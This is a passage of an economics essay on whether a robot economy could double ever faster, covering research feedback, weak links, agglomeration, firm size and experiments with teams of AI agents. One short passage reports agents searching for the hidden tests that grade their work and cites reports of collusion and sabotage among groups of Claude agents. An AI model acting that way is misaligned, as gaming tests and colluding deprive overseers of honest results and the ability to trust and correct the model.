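*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors instead of a single one. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector, such as chips, helps researchers in another, such as software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas, so a sector that could not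 produce explosive growth alone can do so as part of the network.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the economic loop alone makes growth explosive if capital's share of income is above about two-thirds. If better technology also makes each research machine proportionally better at research, the threshold falls to about one-half. Capital's share in American private business was 42% in 2023. In a robot economy everything except land is capital, so capital's share would be about 95%, well above both thresholds.

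The condition is therefore harder to meet for an economy on the way to full automation than for a robot economy. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors makes growth explode within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads fast enough. But that speed is a demanding requirement, and the trends come from computing, where research has been unusually productive. Trammell and Korinek conclude more cautiously that automating research may not transform growth unless machines also take over production. Korinek co-wrote both papers, and the findings are compatible because the simulation also automates a small part of the other sectors.

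### Binder's reply

Binder's calculation assumes no research and lets the economy grow only by building more workers. He writes that new ideas may well become harder to find, but that this doesn't affect his result.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks scarce ideas would prevent an industrial explosion, but it doesn't settle whether doublings would lengthen. Without research, nothing offsets poorer ore and limited land, so the doubling time rises, though slowly on the estimates in earlier sections. Binder expects better technology within a few doublings, because AI minds would by then vastly outnumber human ones, but that forecast depends on how much each extra researcher can find. His calculation also starts after machines have learned to do every job in the supply chain, and reaching that point itself requires research.

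### What machines take over first

Jones, one of the economists who measured research productivity, and his co-author Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over next are, on average, those where human labour is most expensive. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines and the reverse. For example, computers mastered long calculations decades before they could fold a shirt. On this view, the last tasks to be automated will be ones that most people find simple, such as moving around a cluttered building site, whereas people often expect machines to take over simple tasks first and leave progressively harder ones. Many of these last tasks are physical jobs that a robot economy needs.

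Jones and Tonetti treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. No task can make up for the lack of another, so the scarcest one limits output. They call such tasks weak links. In an example from Jones, reported by Conversable Economist, a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person using it is not 100 million times as productive.

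To measure past automation, they had ChatGPT list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, machines did about a third of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% by 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. Combining these estimates with official data on output and income, they found that machines improve faster than people, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in private business.

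A firm switches a task from workers to a machine when the two cost about the same, so it gains almost nothing at first. It gains later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti therefore calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task. Productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. As machines got cheaper, the tasks they already did would have shrunk to almost nothing as a share of costs, so further improvements would have added little to growth.

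The exact size of the loss is uncertain, ranging from 57% to 134% depending on how easily one task can substitute for another. A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. If machines took over tasks at only half the rate that ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6-point gap would shrink to 0.1 points and most of the result would disappear. The loss is smaller in individual industries, where Jones and Tonetti froze automation in 1987, at 57% for cars and 20% for computers.

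The finding describes an economy in which people still do some tasks, whereas machines do every task in a robot economy. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth accelerates without limit once machines do everything. Their evidence is therefore more relevant to how long full automation takes, and to what happens if a few tasks remain unautomated, than to how fast a robot economy would double in size.

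### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti then project their model forward, with automation and research each speeding up the other. If AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had never accelerated. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

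Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that the delay occurs because growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts.

Jones and Tonetti's projections have changed considerably between drafts. In January 2026, they projected output 19% above trend by 2060. More important, growth in the main case explodes after 178 years in their slides *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), but in the March draft it never explodes and settles at about 19% a year in the distant future. Most of the change comes from a lower elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.3 instead of 0.5.

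The 178 years come from a simple equation:

years until growth explodes = 1 ÷ (strength of the feedback × initial growth rate)

The model's feedback strength was 0.4 and its initial growth rate was 1.4% a year. With the same feedback, an economy that already doubled every year would reach the explosion in under four years. The explosion in the model is slow largely because it starts from today's growth rate.

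The projections also cover three assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually do every task, never do a few per cent of tasks, or approach full automation without reaching it. In the projection based on private business, the three paths look the same for 75 years and then separate, so we can't tell from past data which path the economy is on.

### One task in twenty

Binder responds to the weak-links argument by saying that workers can switch tasks. If people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can all do that one, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar point in May 2026, quoted in Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent*. He said that if machines do 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%.

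| Share of today's human work that still needs people | Growth in output before workers run out | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10-fold | 3.3 |
| 5% | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 |
| 0.2% | 500-fold | 9 |

If people were needed for only one task in 500, the robot economy would run out of sunlight and human workers at about the same time.

Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which 5% of tasks always need people. With their preferred elasticity, perfect automation of everything else raises output only 3.6-fold. Binder's estimate is 20-fold, and the difference comes mostly from what happens to the freed workers. Jones and Tonetti's formula holds the output of the last tasks constant, as if the freed workers stopped working. If those workers move to the last tasks, and people did all the tasks to begin with, the same model gives a 72-fold rise. Binder's figure is lower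 than that because he implicitly assumes that every unit of output needs the last tasks in fixed proportion. His assumption that freed workers move to the remaining tasks is more realistic, since people who lose their jobs to machines would look for other work.

But the table holds only if the one task in 20 is 5% of the work people do now. It could instead be 5% of all tasks, including those machines already do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people now do about 19% of tasks, so concentrating them on the last 5% would give each of those tasks about four times as many workers, which allows only two doublings. Even if the table holds, an economy that doubled every year would have to move nearly its whole workforce into a few occupations in just over four years, and many people could not learn to be electricians that quickly.

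Which tasks are automated last also matters. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include calming a patient with dementia, teaching kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring an old building. Of these, only rewiring has much to do with building factories. Binder argues that how fast physical output can grow doesn't depend on whether machines can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. Such jobs could hold down GDP, which counts services, while the production of steel and robots kept doubling.

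In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor makes the same distinction and expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. Bayesian Investor thinks robots now mainly lack ordinary hardware engineering and training data, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case from a recent talk by Jones. On this view, weak links remain after 2030 but are things like energy supply and seldom involve human labour.

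### How fast the last tasks disappear

Once an economy has moved all its workers into the last tasks, it can double again only if machines automate half of those that remain. At the historical rate of about 2% of the remaining tasks a year, that would take 35 years, about as long as a rich economy takes to double today. An economy that had doubled every year would slow to this rate after four or five doublings.

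The historical rate of automation per year may be the wrong guide, because automation may depend on the size of the economy instead of the calendar, as mining and manufacturing costs did. Between 1950 and 2023, the share of tasks that people did fell from 67% to 19%, while American output rose about tenfold. If automation does depend on the size of the economy, that share falls by about a third each time output doubles. A robot economy that started with one task in 20 still needing people would then double nine or ten times before running out of workers, and by that point it would have reached the energy ceiling anyway.

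Size may matter because automating a task usually has a fixed cost, such as training an AI model to do it, and a larger economy can spread that cost over more output. *AI and Scale* (Li, Qiu and Thompson, 2025) builds this into a model of automation and applies it to computer vision. If, for example, training robots for a rare job costs $20 million and firms now spend $3 million a year on the people who do it, the training takes nearly seven years to pay for itself. After the economy has doubled twice and needs four times as much of this work, it takes 20 months. Growth would therefore lead firms to automate tasks that people still do only because they are too rare to be worth automating. People would keep doing any tasks that no amount of training could teach a machine, and the number of such tasks is unknown.

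## Comparisons of cities and industrial regions

A growing economy can also put more of its producers close together. Firms in big cities and industrial districts usually produce more than similar firms elsewhere with the same number of workers and machines. Economists call the benefits of being near other firms agglomeration economies. If robot factories also benefited from being close together, expansion would raise their productivity and offset part of the slowdown caused by scarcer land and ore.

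### Why neighbours make firms more productive

Combes, Duranton and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Agglomeration Economies with History, Geology, and Worker Effects*, group the benefits into sharing, matching and learning.

Firms in the same place can share suppliers that no single firm could keep busy. In *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers*, Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti (2010) give the example of a high-tech firm that needs a specialised technician to fix a machine and gets one sooner and more cheaply in Silicon Valley than in the Nevada desert. Short distances also make deliveries cheaper.

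Matching is better where many employers are hiring and many people are looking for jobs, because each job is more likely to go to someone who suits it. A big labour market also partly insures workers against layoffs, because when one firm lays people off, another is probably hiring.

People learn by picking up ideas from others nearby. Inventors, for example, are more likely to cite patents from their own metropolitan area than from elsewhere.

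### What doubling the density does

Researchers summarise the productivity gain from denser employment as an elasticity, e. Doubling the density of jobs multiplies productivity by 2^e, so an elasticity of 0.05 means a gain of 3.5%.

A simple comparison overstates the gain from density for two reasons. Places that were productive to begin with attract more workers, so density can be a result of high productivity. Able, ambitious people, who would earn more than average anywhere, also tend to move to dense places. Combes and colleagues addressed the first problem by using geology and old population records to predict density, since neither should affect today's wages directly. For the second, they followed the same people as they moved between 306 French employment areas.

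| What the estimate allows for | Elasticity of wages | Gain from doubling density |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.05 | 3.5% |
| Productive places attracting workers | 0.04 | 2.8% |
| Able workers choosing dense places | 0.033 | 2.3% |
| Both | 0.027 | 1.9% |
| Both, and the influence of neighbouring areas | 0.02 | 1.4% |

More than half of the apparent gain disappears. In *Unraveling urban advantages*, Donovan, Graaff and colleagues (2024) reached a similar figure from 6,684 estimates in 294 studies. They put the elasticity between 0.015 and 0.039, a gain of 1.0–2.7% per doubling, and found that the published literature leans towards high estimates.

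Grover, Lall and Timmis, in *Agglomeration Economies in Developing Countries*, cite work in which doubling a city's size goes with 19% higher productivity in China and 12% in India, against 4–6% in rich countries. But after adjusting for differences between studies, they found that elasticities were at most one percentage point higher in developing countries.

Dense places might also look productive because tougher competition drives weak firms out of business. Morozov (2026), in *Is Productivity Advantage of Cities Really Down To Shift, Dilation, and Truncation?*, finds that this effect may explain none of the advantage in Spain. *Disentangling agglomeration economies from selection under policy distortions in China* finds that both this effect and the benefits of firms locating near each other seem to matter in Chinese food processing, textiles and electronics.

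Without agglomeration, land with a β of 0.05 lowers the growth rate by 3.4% per doubling of capital. If density doubled every time a robot economy did, agglomeration would reduce this fall to 0.8–2.4%, using Donovan and colleagues' range of elasticities. On these estimates, doubling times would still lengthen, but more slowly.

### When a large plant arrives

Greenstone and colleagues studied what happens to existing factories when a big new one opens in the same county. Firms pick counties with good transport and plenty of skilled workers, so comparing these counties with average ones would be misleading. BMW, for instance, considered 250 sites worldwide, narrowed them to 20 American counties and then to two finalists, and chose South Carolina over Nebraska.

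A trade magazine regularly reported the winners and runners-up when counties competed for new plants. Greenstone and colleagues matched 47 new plants to data on existing factories and compared the winning counties with the 73 that narrowly lost. Productivity had followed similar trends in both groups for the previous seven years. Five years after the opening, existing plants were 12% more productive in the winning counties than in the losing ones. The estimated effect was negative in a comparison that ignored the runners-up.

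A 12% productivity gain is surprisingly large, given that the new plants were equivalent to about 9% of the average county's output. At an elasticity of 0.05, even doubling local industry would raise productivity by only 3.5%. Older factories may have copied better methods from the large modern plants, which would be a gain from catching up rather than from density. Results also varied widely, and existing plants in some counties became less productive.

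Giroud, Lenzu and colleagues found evidence for the copying explanation. When a large plant raised productivity in one county, productivity also rose at factories hundreds of miles away that belonged to firms with a plant in that county. A robot economy in which every factory already used the best methods would gain little from further copying.

### Industrial clusters in China

The gains from industrial clustering can reverse, as they did in China. *Industrial clusters in the long run* (Heblich, Seror and colleagues, 2026) studies the "Million-Rouble Plants" that China built in the 1950s during its short alliance with the Soviet Union. The positions of friendly and enemy airbases influenced where the plants went, which makes it easier to separate the plants' effects from the advantages of their locations. In 1982, counties with such a plant were 80% more productive than comparable counties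 without one, but by 2010 they were 20% less productive.

Local firms caused the decline because they had low productivity, innovated little and charged high markups over cost. Heblich and colleagues blame specialisation, because other firms had little to learn from in counties built around one kind of industry, and few new clusters formed.

Other Chinese clusters have done better. *Geographic Clustering and Resource Reallocation Across Firms in Chinese Industries* finds that clustering raises productivity, partly because firms enter and leave the market more easily and resources shift towards better firms. So the mix of industries in a place seems to matter as well as their number. A robot economy would make mostly machinery and metals, so its firms might have fewer kinds of neighbour to learn from than firms in a city.

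### The urban scaling formula

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, proposed that many features of a city follow from its population:

total = constant × population^s

The amount per person rises with city size if the exponent s is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. For total wages in 361 American metropolitan areas, s was 1.12. At that exponent, if a city of one million people earns $50 billion in total, a city of two million would earn $50 billion × 2^1.12, or about $109 billion. Average pay would be 8.7% higher in the larger city, at $54,300 per person instead of $50,000.

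| Quantity | Exponent | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, United States | 1.27 | +21% |
| Serious crimes, United States | 1.16 | +12% |
| GDP, China | 1.15 | +11% |
| Total wages, United States | 1.12 | +9% |
| Housing units, United States | 1.00 | None |
| Electrical cable, Germany | 0.87 | −9% |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | −11% |

Bettencourt and colleagues also derive a growth equation in which a city uses its resources to support its existing people and add more. If resources rise less than in proportion to population, supporting the existing population eventually takes all the resources, and growth follows an S-curve. If they rise in proportion, growth is exponential. If they rise faster, the population accelerates towards infinity at a finite date, typically a few decades away for a large city. Resources would run short first, so they argue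 that a city avoids stagnation or collapse only if major innovations arrive at ever shorter intervals.

A scaling exponent of 1.12 would change the forecast for a robot economy. If agglomeration added 0.12 to the exponent on capital while land subtracted 0.05, growth after nine doublings would be about 1.5 times as fast as at the start. With Combes and colleagues' elasticity of 0.02 instead of 0.12, it would be 17% slower than at the start. The scaling exponents don't correct for able people choosing to live in big cities, which is a good reason to prefer 0.02.

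### Where a city ends

The exponents also depend on where researchers draw a city's boundary. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013), Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues divided England and Wales into cities in more than 20,000 ways, varying the population density and level of commuting to the centre required for an area to be included. Most quantities, including total income, rose roughly in proportion to population whichever boundaries they used.

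The exponent relating patents to city population depended on which cities were counted. It was above 1 when Arcaute and colleagues included every city of more than 10,000 people, but indistinguishable from 1 when they included only those above 50,000. The places with the most patents for their size were university towns and technology centres such as Cambridge, not the biggest cities.

*The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) notes that for some quantities the exponent moves from one side of 1 to the other when the definition of a city changes. One cause is that wider boundaries include thinly populated outskirts. According to *Intra-settlement scaling across the urban–rural continuum*, this often brings exponents that are below 1 closer to 1 in American data.

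### Comparing cities and following them

Most of these studies compare places at one time, so they are only indirect evidence of how an economy changes as it grows. Comparing small and large cities predicts a city's future only if small cities will resemble the large ones as they grow. *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) tested this by following individual cities over time.

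Across 363 American metropolitan areas in 2006, the exponent relating total wages to population was 1.13. Within individual areas from 1969 to 2015, the exponent averaged between 4 and 5. A city whose total wages grow 5% a year while its population grows 1% has an exponent of 5, but much of that wage growth would have happened without any new residents. Neither the comparison across areas nor the one over time isolates the effect of size.

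Their results for land are more useful. In a comparison of 19 cities, a city with twice the population covered only about 40–60% more land, which suggests that cities get denser as they grow. But as individual cities grew, their land area increased roughly in step with their populations, so their density hardly changed. If a robot economy's industrial regions spread outwards in the same way, the economy could double in size without doubling its density, and it would miss most of the gains from density.

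*Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (Musso, Rybski and colleagues, 2026) covers 99 countries since 1975 and the United States since 1850. Large cities grow faster than small ones early in a country's urbanisation, but cities of all sizes later grow at similar rates. Possible causes include rising congestion and housing costs and slower migration from the countryside. The data measure population, not output, so they don't show whether productivity in large cities stopped rising.

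### The costs of size and the best size for a city

Crowding raises rents and wages, lengthens journeys and concentrates pollution. Greenstone and colleagues found that labour became more expensive in the counties that won new plants, so firms' profits rose by less than their productivity. In developing countries, Grover and colleagues found no evidence of a net productivity gain after accounting for the high costs of working in cities. *Proximity without Productivity* (2022) describes such places as "sterile agglomerations", which have many people but are not efficient.

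A city has a best size if the costs of crowding rise faster with size than the benefits do. Combes and colleagues assume in their model that the cost of living rises this way. For illustration, suppose output per worker starts at $50,000 in a city of one million and rises with an elasticity of 0.04, while the costs of crowding start at $3,000 per worker and rise with an elasticity of 0.4.

| Population | Output per worker | Costs of size per worker | Remainder |
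|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | $47,300 | $1,720 | $45,580 |
| 1 million | $50,000 | $3,000 | $47,000 |
| 4 million | $52,850 | $5,220 | $47,630 |
| 16 million | $55,860 | $9,090 | $46,770 |
| 64 million | $59,050 | $15,830 | $43,220 |

The best size is about four million people. A city four times larger or smaller than that loses only 1–2%, which may be why cities of very different sizes coexist. Bettencourt and colleagues reject the idea of a best size, because in their equation innovation can keep a city growing indefinitely. Their argument depends on exponents well above 1, which the English and French results call into question.

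### Which gains would survive full automation

Robot factories would still need parts, repairs and heavy materials, so they would still benefit from shared suppliers and short distances. The evidence for these benefits is mixed. In Greenstone and colleagues' study, plants gained more if they used similar workers and technology to the new plant, but buying from it or selling to it made little difference. However, an earlier version of the review, Donovan, de Graaff and colleagues (2021), *Unravelling urban advantages*, found that elasticities were 0.021 lower in studies that accounted for links to suppliers, which suggests that these links explain part of the benefit of density.

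Elasticities for manufacturing have also fallen over six decades, possibly because freight became cheaper. Self-driving lorries would make freight cheaper still, so distance would matter less.

The benefit of matching workers to jobs better would disappear, because a general-purpose robot could load the software for any job. The insurance benefit might survive for specialised machines, because neighbouring factories could share a few spare presses or cranes instead of each keeping its own.

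Knowledge would still spread, but perhaps no longer because factories are near each other. If a robot in one factory learned a better way to weld, the skill could be copied to all of the owner's other factories the same day, much as the firms that Giroud and colleagues studied passed improvements between distant plants. Rival owners might keep such skills secret. If they shared them, the benefit would depend on the size of the whole economy, not the density of any one region, and experience curves already include that kind of learning.

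The disadvantages of size would also change. Machines need no homes or schools, but they would still compete for land, face delays on crowded freight routes and heat their surroundings. Larger regions would also need power from further away. A region that used one terawatt would need about 25,000 square kilometres of tightly packed solar panels, at an average distance of about 60 km from the centre. At 100 terawatts, five times what the world uses now, the average distance would be about 600 km. In Binder's lightweight power system, that would lengthen the energy payback time from under five days to nearly eight.

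Robot regions would therefore probably have a best size too. Once they reached it, the economy could grow by building more regions of the same size, and agglomeration would not change doubling times until good sites ran out.

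## Studies of large organisations and of teams of AI agents

A growing economy has more producers to coordinate, wherever its factories are. Large organisations spend much of their effort on coordination, and economists have long suspected that this effort grows faster than the organisation does. Economists call a rise in unit cost with size a diseconomy of scale. If a robot economy behaved like one enormous company, diseconomies of scale could lengthen its doubling times even if it had plenty of land and ore.

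### Why one firm doesn't make everything

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices can direct production. He answered that using a market costs something, because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate contracts. A firm avoids many of these costs, since a manager can order a worker to move to another department. Coase then asked why, in that case, one big firm doesn't produce everything.

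Coase suggested that as a firm takes on more transactions, each extra one costs more to organise, and managers more often put workers and machines to the wrong use. The firm stops growing when one more transaction would cost as much to organise inside it as on the market or in another firm. He expected these costs to rise fastest in firms with scattered sites, varied work and frequently changing prices. Prices would change a great deal in an economy that doubled every year.

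*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) helps to explain the managers' mistakes. Much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, such as which machine is idle this afternoon. The person on the spot has this knowledge, but can use it only if they are allowed to make the decision.

### Control lost at each level

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) models a hierarchy in which each level carries out only part of what the level above intended, so the losses compound from level to level. The table assumes that each manager has ten subordinates and that each level carries out 90% of what the level above intended.

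| Levels below the head | Workers at the bottom | Share of the head's intentions they carry out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59% |
| 7 | 10 million | 48% |
| 9 | 1 billion | 39% |

A tenfold larger workforce needs one more level, so each doubling of the workforce lowers output per worker by about 3.1%. Limited land has a similar effect, lowering the growth rate by 3.4% per doubling when β is 0.05. If a whole robot economy were one firm like this, its doubling time would lengthen from a year to 16 months over nine doublings.

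However, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) showed that whether control loss limits a firm's size depends on supervision. If employees can't tell when someone is checking their work, the height of the hierarchy doesn't limit the firm's size.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, are more pessimistic. In their model, the quality of communication between levels changes over time. They conjecture from simulations that every organisation in the model eventually becomes permanently uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. The simulations do not show that real firms behave this way.

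### What the records of firms show

Canbäck argues in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (2002) that firms would presumably be much larger without diseconomies of scale. At the time of his research, no American business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy. Walmart and Amazon now each employ well over a million people, so the million-employee limit was not fixed.

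Bigger firms are also more productive on average. The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen have surveyed how well firms are managed, including how they track output, set targets and promote staff. Larger firms tend to score higher, but this may be because well-managed firms grow.

An experiment in Indian textile mills gives better evidence that management matters. Bloom and other economists gave some mills free consulting, which raised their productivity by 17% in a year. But a firm's size was more closely correlated with the number of male relatives its owner had than with the quality of its management, because owners were reluctant to let outsiders run their plants. Poor management probably also accounts for some of the gap between average and best plants in Binder's calculation.

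### What copies of an AI could change

AI managers could avoid some of these problems. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and training, can exchange long reports in seconds and don't get tired. An owner who trusted one copy would have some reason to trust the rest, and wouldn't need relatives to run new plants. If each level carried out 99% of what the level above intended, the one-firm economy's doubling time would lengthen by only about ten days over nine doublings.

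Supervision would be easier too, because software can log everything an agent does. Copies also seem to coordinate easily. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes agents that had to choose between two meaningless options and converged on one without instruction or reward. But choosing the same option is a much simpler problem than running a steel industry.

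Cheaper communication doesn't necessarily favour large firms. Coase noted that the telephone would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using the market more than the cost of organising work within them. AI agents that negotiated contracts cheaply could also make firms smaller.

Larger teams of agents may also be harder to coordinate. Sixteen agents form 120 pairs, and 1,000 agents form almost 500,000, so it soon becomes impractical for every agent to communicate with every other. A hierarchy of 1,000 agents needs only 999 links, but instructions may become less accurate as they pass down it.

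Some work also has to happen in sequence. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most that extra workers can speed up a project:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Amdahl's law gives the most that extra workers can speed up a job when part of it has to be done in order. If that part is 5% of the work, 16 agents finish about nine times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents just under 20 times as fast. No number of agents can do better than 20 times. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that teams of language models run into the limits this law predicts.

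But Amdahl's law applies to a single project of fixed size. A growing economy can start more projects at once, as it can with mines, so steps that must happen in order only lengthen the construction lag.

### Experiments with small teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest controlled comparison of single AI agents with teams. It tested nine AI models on six kinds of task, with agents working alone or in teams of up to four, and compared four ways of organising the team. The table gives average success rates.

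| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among AI agents, because one can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In a crafting task, which does not divide well, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the blocks and made the item in three steps. A team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory, and used up its budget on messages. Teams tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

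Teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as much computing as a single agent to reach the same performance. Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' logs that teams whose members never communicated amplified errors 17-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a lead agent that checked the work. The teams' final failure rate, however, was only 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so the experiment measures the effect of dividing a fixed effort. In a robot economy, new workers would bring new computing power, so total output would fall only if losses from poor coordination exceeded what those workers added.

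### Experiments with larger teams

Teams of AI agents can perform much worse when no agent has all the information, which is a small-scale version of Hayek's problem. *Silo-Bench* (2026) gives each agent part of the data and compares the team with a single agent that has all of it. Teams of two had success rates 15–49% lower than the single agent's. On the harder tasks, the success rates of teams of 50 were 80–100% lower.

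Adding agents can still raise total output. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that going from 10 to 20 agents generally raised it for competent models, although efficiency per agent fell from 95% to 30% for GPT-5-mini and from 45% to 18% for o3. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents on research tasks. Larger teams generally did better, but with one model a team of three beat a team of five, and cost always rose with team size.

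Crowding can also reduce total output. In *COOP²* (2026), agents competed for resources and tools in a simulated world. When the agents didn't communicate, six GPT-5.4 agents scored 15% less than three. Making the three communicate through a central agent reduced their score by 67%, because messages interrupted plans that were already good. But the supply of resources was fixed, so the loss from crowding is more like the effect of land scarcity than of bad management.

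In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded every message and file in 1,902 programming runs by teams of up to 16 agents. As teams grew, the number of messages at first rose almost with the square of team size, but much of this came from a single round of introductions, and growth levelled off in the largest teams. Sharing files instead of sending messages cut the text that eight agents generated by 42% on one task but added overhead on another. Naming one agent as coordinator gave no reliable improvement.

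Some teams failed because a decision was no single agent's job. Destefanis and Aste split an eight-step calculation among eight agents, and all ten runs failed because the agents didn't settle whether to round the figures at every step or only at the end. They discussed rounding each time but never agreed. Human organisations have the same trouble at the boundaries between departments.

In about four-fifths of 244 further runs, agents searched for the hidden tests that would grade their work, although nobody had told them to. Copies may therefore share a goal that their owner doesn't have, and a copy that checks another's work may have the same fault. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents. Agents cooperated well when they could use each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggled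 as lasting peers without a clear hierarchy.

### Projects with hundreds or thousands of agents

Large projects have done much better than one might expect from the experiments, mainly because their designers reduced the need to communicate. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Cursor, which makes coding tools, tried to build a web browser with AI agents. Twenty agents of equal rank claimed tasks through a shared file that only one could edit at a time, and they got as much done as one to three agents would have.

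Lin then had planning agents split the work among sub-planners and workers. Workers did not communicate with each other, and each sent back one report when it finished. This system ran for a week and reached about 1,000 saved code changes an hour. A Cursor engineer told the programmer Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak. An agent that checked and merged the other agents' work became a bottleneck, so Lin removed it. The error rate stayed small and constant. Lin reports that the amount of text the agents generated rose in proportion to their number, but this measures activity rather than useful work, and the browser was never meant for real use.

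In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used 16 agents to write a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. Work went smoothly while each agent could fix a different failed test. But when the agents had to get the whole Linux kernel to compile, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with an existing compiler, which gave each agent different files to work on. How well a task can be divided among agents therefore depends partly on how the work is set up.

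Checking work takes extra effort, but that effort can stay proportional to output. When 64 Claude agents translated the software tool Bun into another programming language in 11 days, two agents reviewed the work of each agent that wrote code. If that ratio stays the same at any size, so much reviewing slows every doubling, but by the same amount each time.

The largest of these projects that allows a rough comparison between team sizes is Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a computer can check line by line. The first version took dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers later took 28.7 hours and generated a third as much text. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in a database. The later team used a newer model and started with 47 results from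 the first proof, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team size. But it shows that a thousand agents can work on one project without losing all the gains to coordination.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, accepts that more agents finish work faster but argues that they add little ability to solve harder problems. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, widely attributed to a large swarm of agents, is a possible counterexample, though nobody has shown how a small team would have done. Naam also notes that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (units of text that a model processes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Such diminishing returns matter more for how fast technology improves than for building another factory to an existing design.

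### Many firms instead of one

Diseconomies of scale within firms limit their size, but an economy can grow by adding firms. If the best size for a firm is 1,000 factories, an economy of 100 such firms can double by adding 100 more. This follows from Coase's rule that a firm stops expanding when another firm can do the work as cheaply.

Prices let these firms coordinate without sharing their plans. Hayek argued that when a metal becomes scarce, a higher price is enough to make its users save it, even if they don't know what caused the shortage. Each new firm therefore needs to know its suppliers' prices but not what every other firm is doing.

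Control loss could slow the whole economy if one government or company ran all of it, perhaps after a war or a wave of mergers. Even then, the owner could let divisions trade with each other and make their own decisions, as many large companies do.

Markets also have costs, and these might rise with the size of the economy. Firms would have more suppliers to choose from and more contracts to enforce, and they would need common standards to avoid failures like the one over rounding. If these costs took 10% of output at the start and their share rose by one percentage point with each doubling, they would take 19% after nine doublings. The economy would then grow a tenth more slowly than at the start, so a doubling that had taken a year would take about 13 months.

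## Sudden surges in demand: power grids, freight and chips

Firms that trade with each other also share networks such as power lines, ports and roads, and many depend on the same few makers of specialised equipment. A robot economy would put more load on all of these at once. Demand for container shipping jumped in 2021, and demand for electricity and memory chips has jumped since. These surges are natural experiments in what happens when demand grows faster than the capacity of shared networks and suppliers.

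A delay that stays the same length slows a robot economy once. Doublings get longer only if the delay grows as the economy does.

### Why waits rise steeply near capacity

Suppose a port has one berth, and unloading a ship takes a day on average. If ships arrive at random and some take longer to unload than others, a standard formula gives the average wait before unloading starts:

average wait = unloading time × u ÷ (1 − u)

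Here u is the share of time the berth is busy. The last column shows the result for a port with ten such berths and ten times as many ships.

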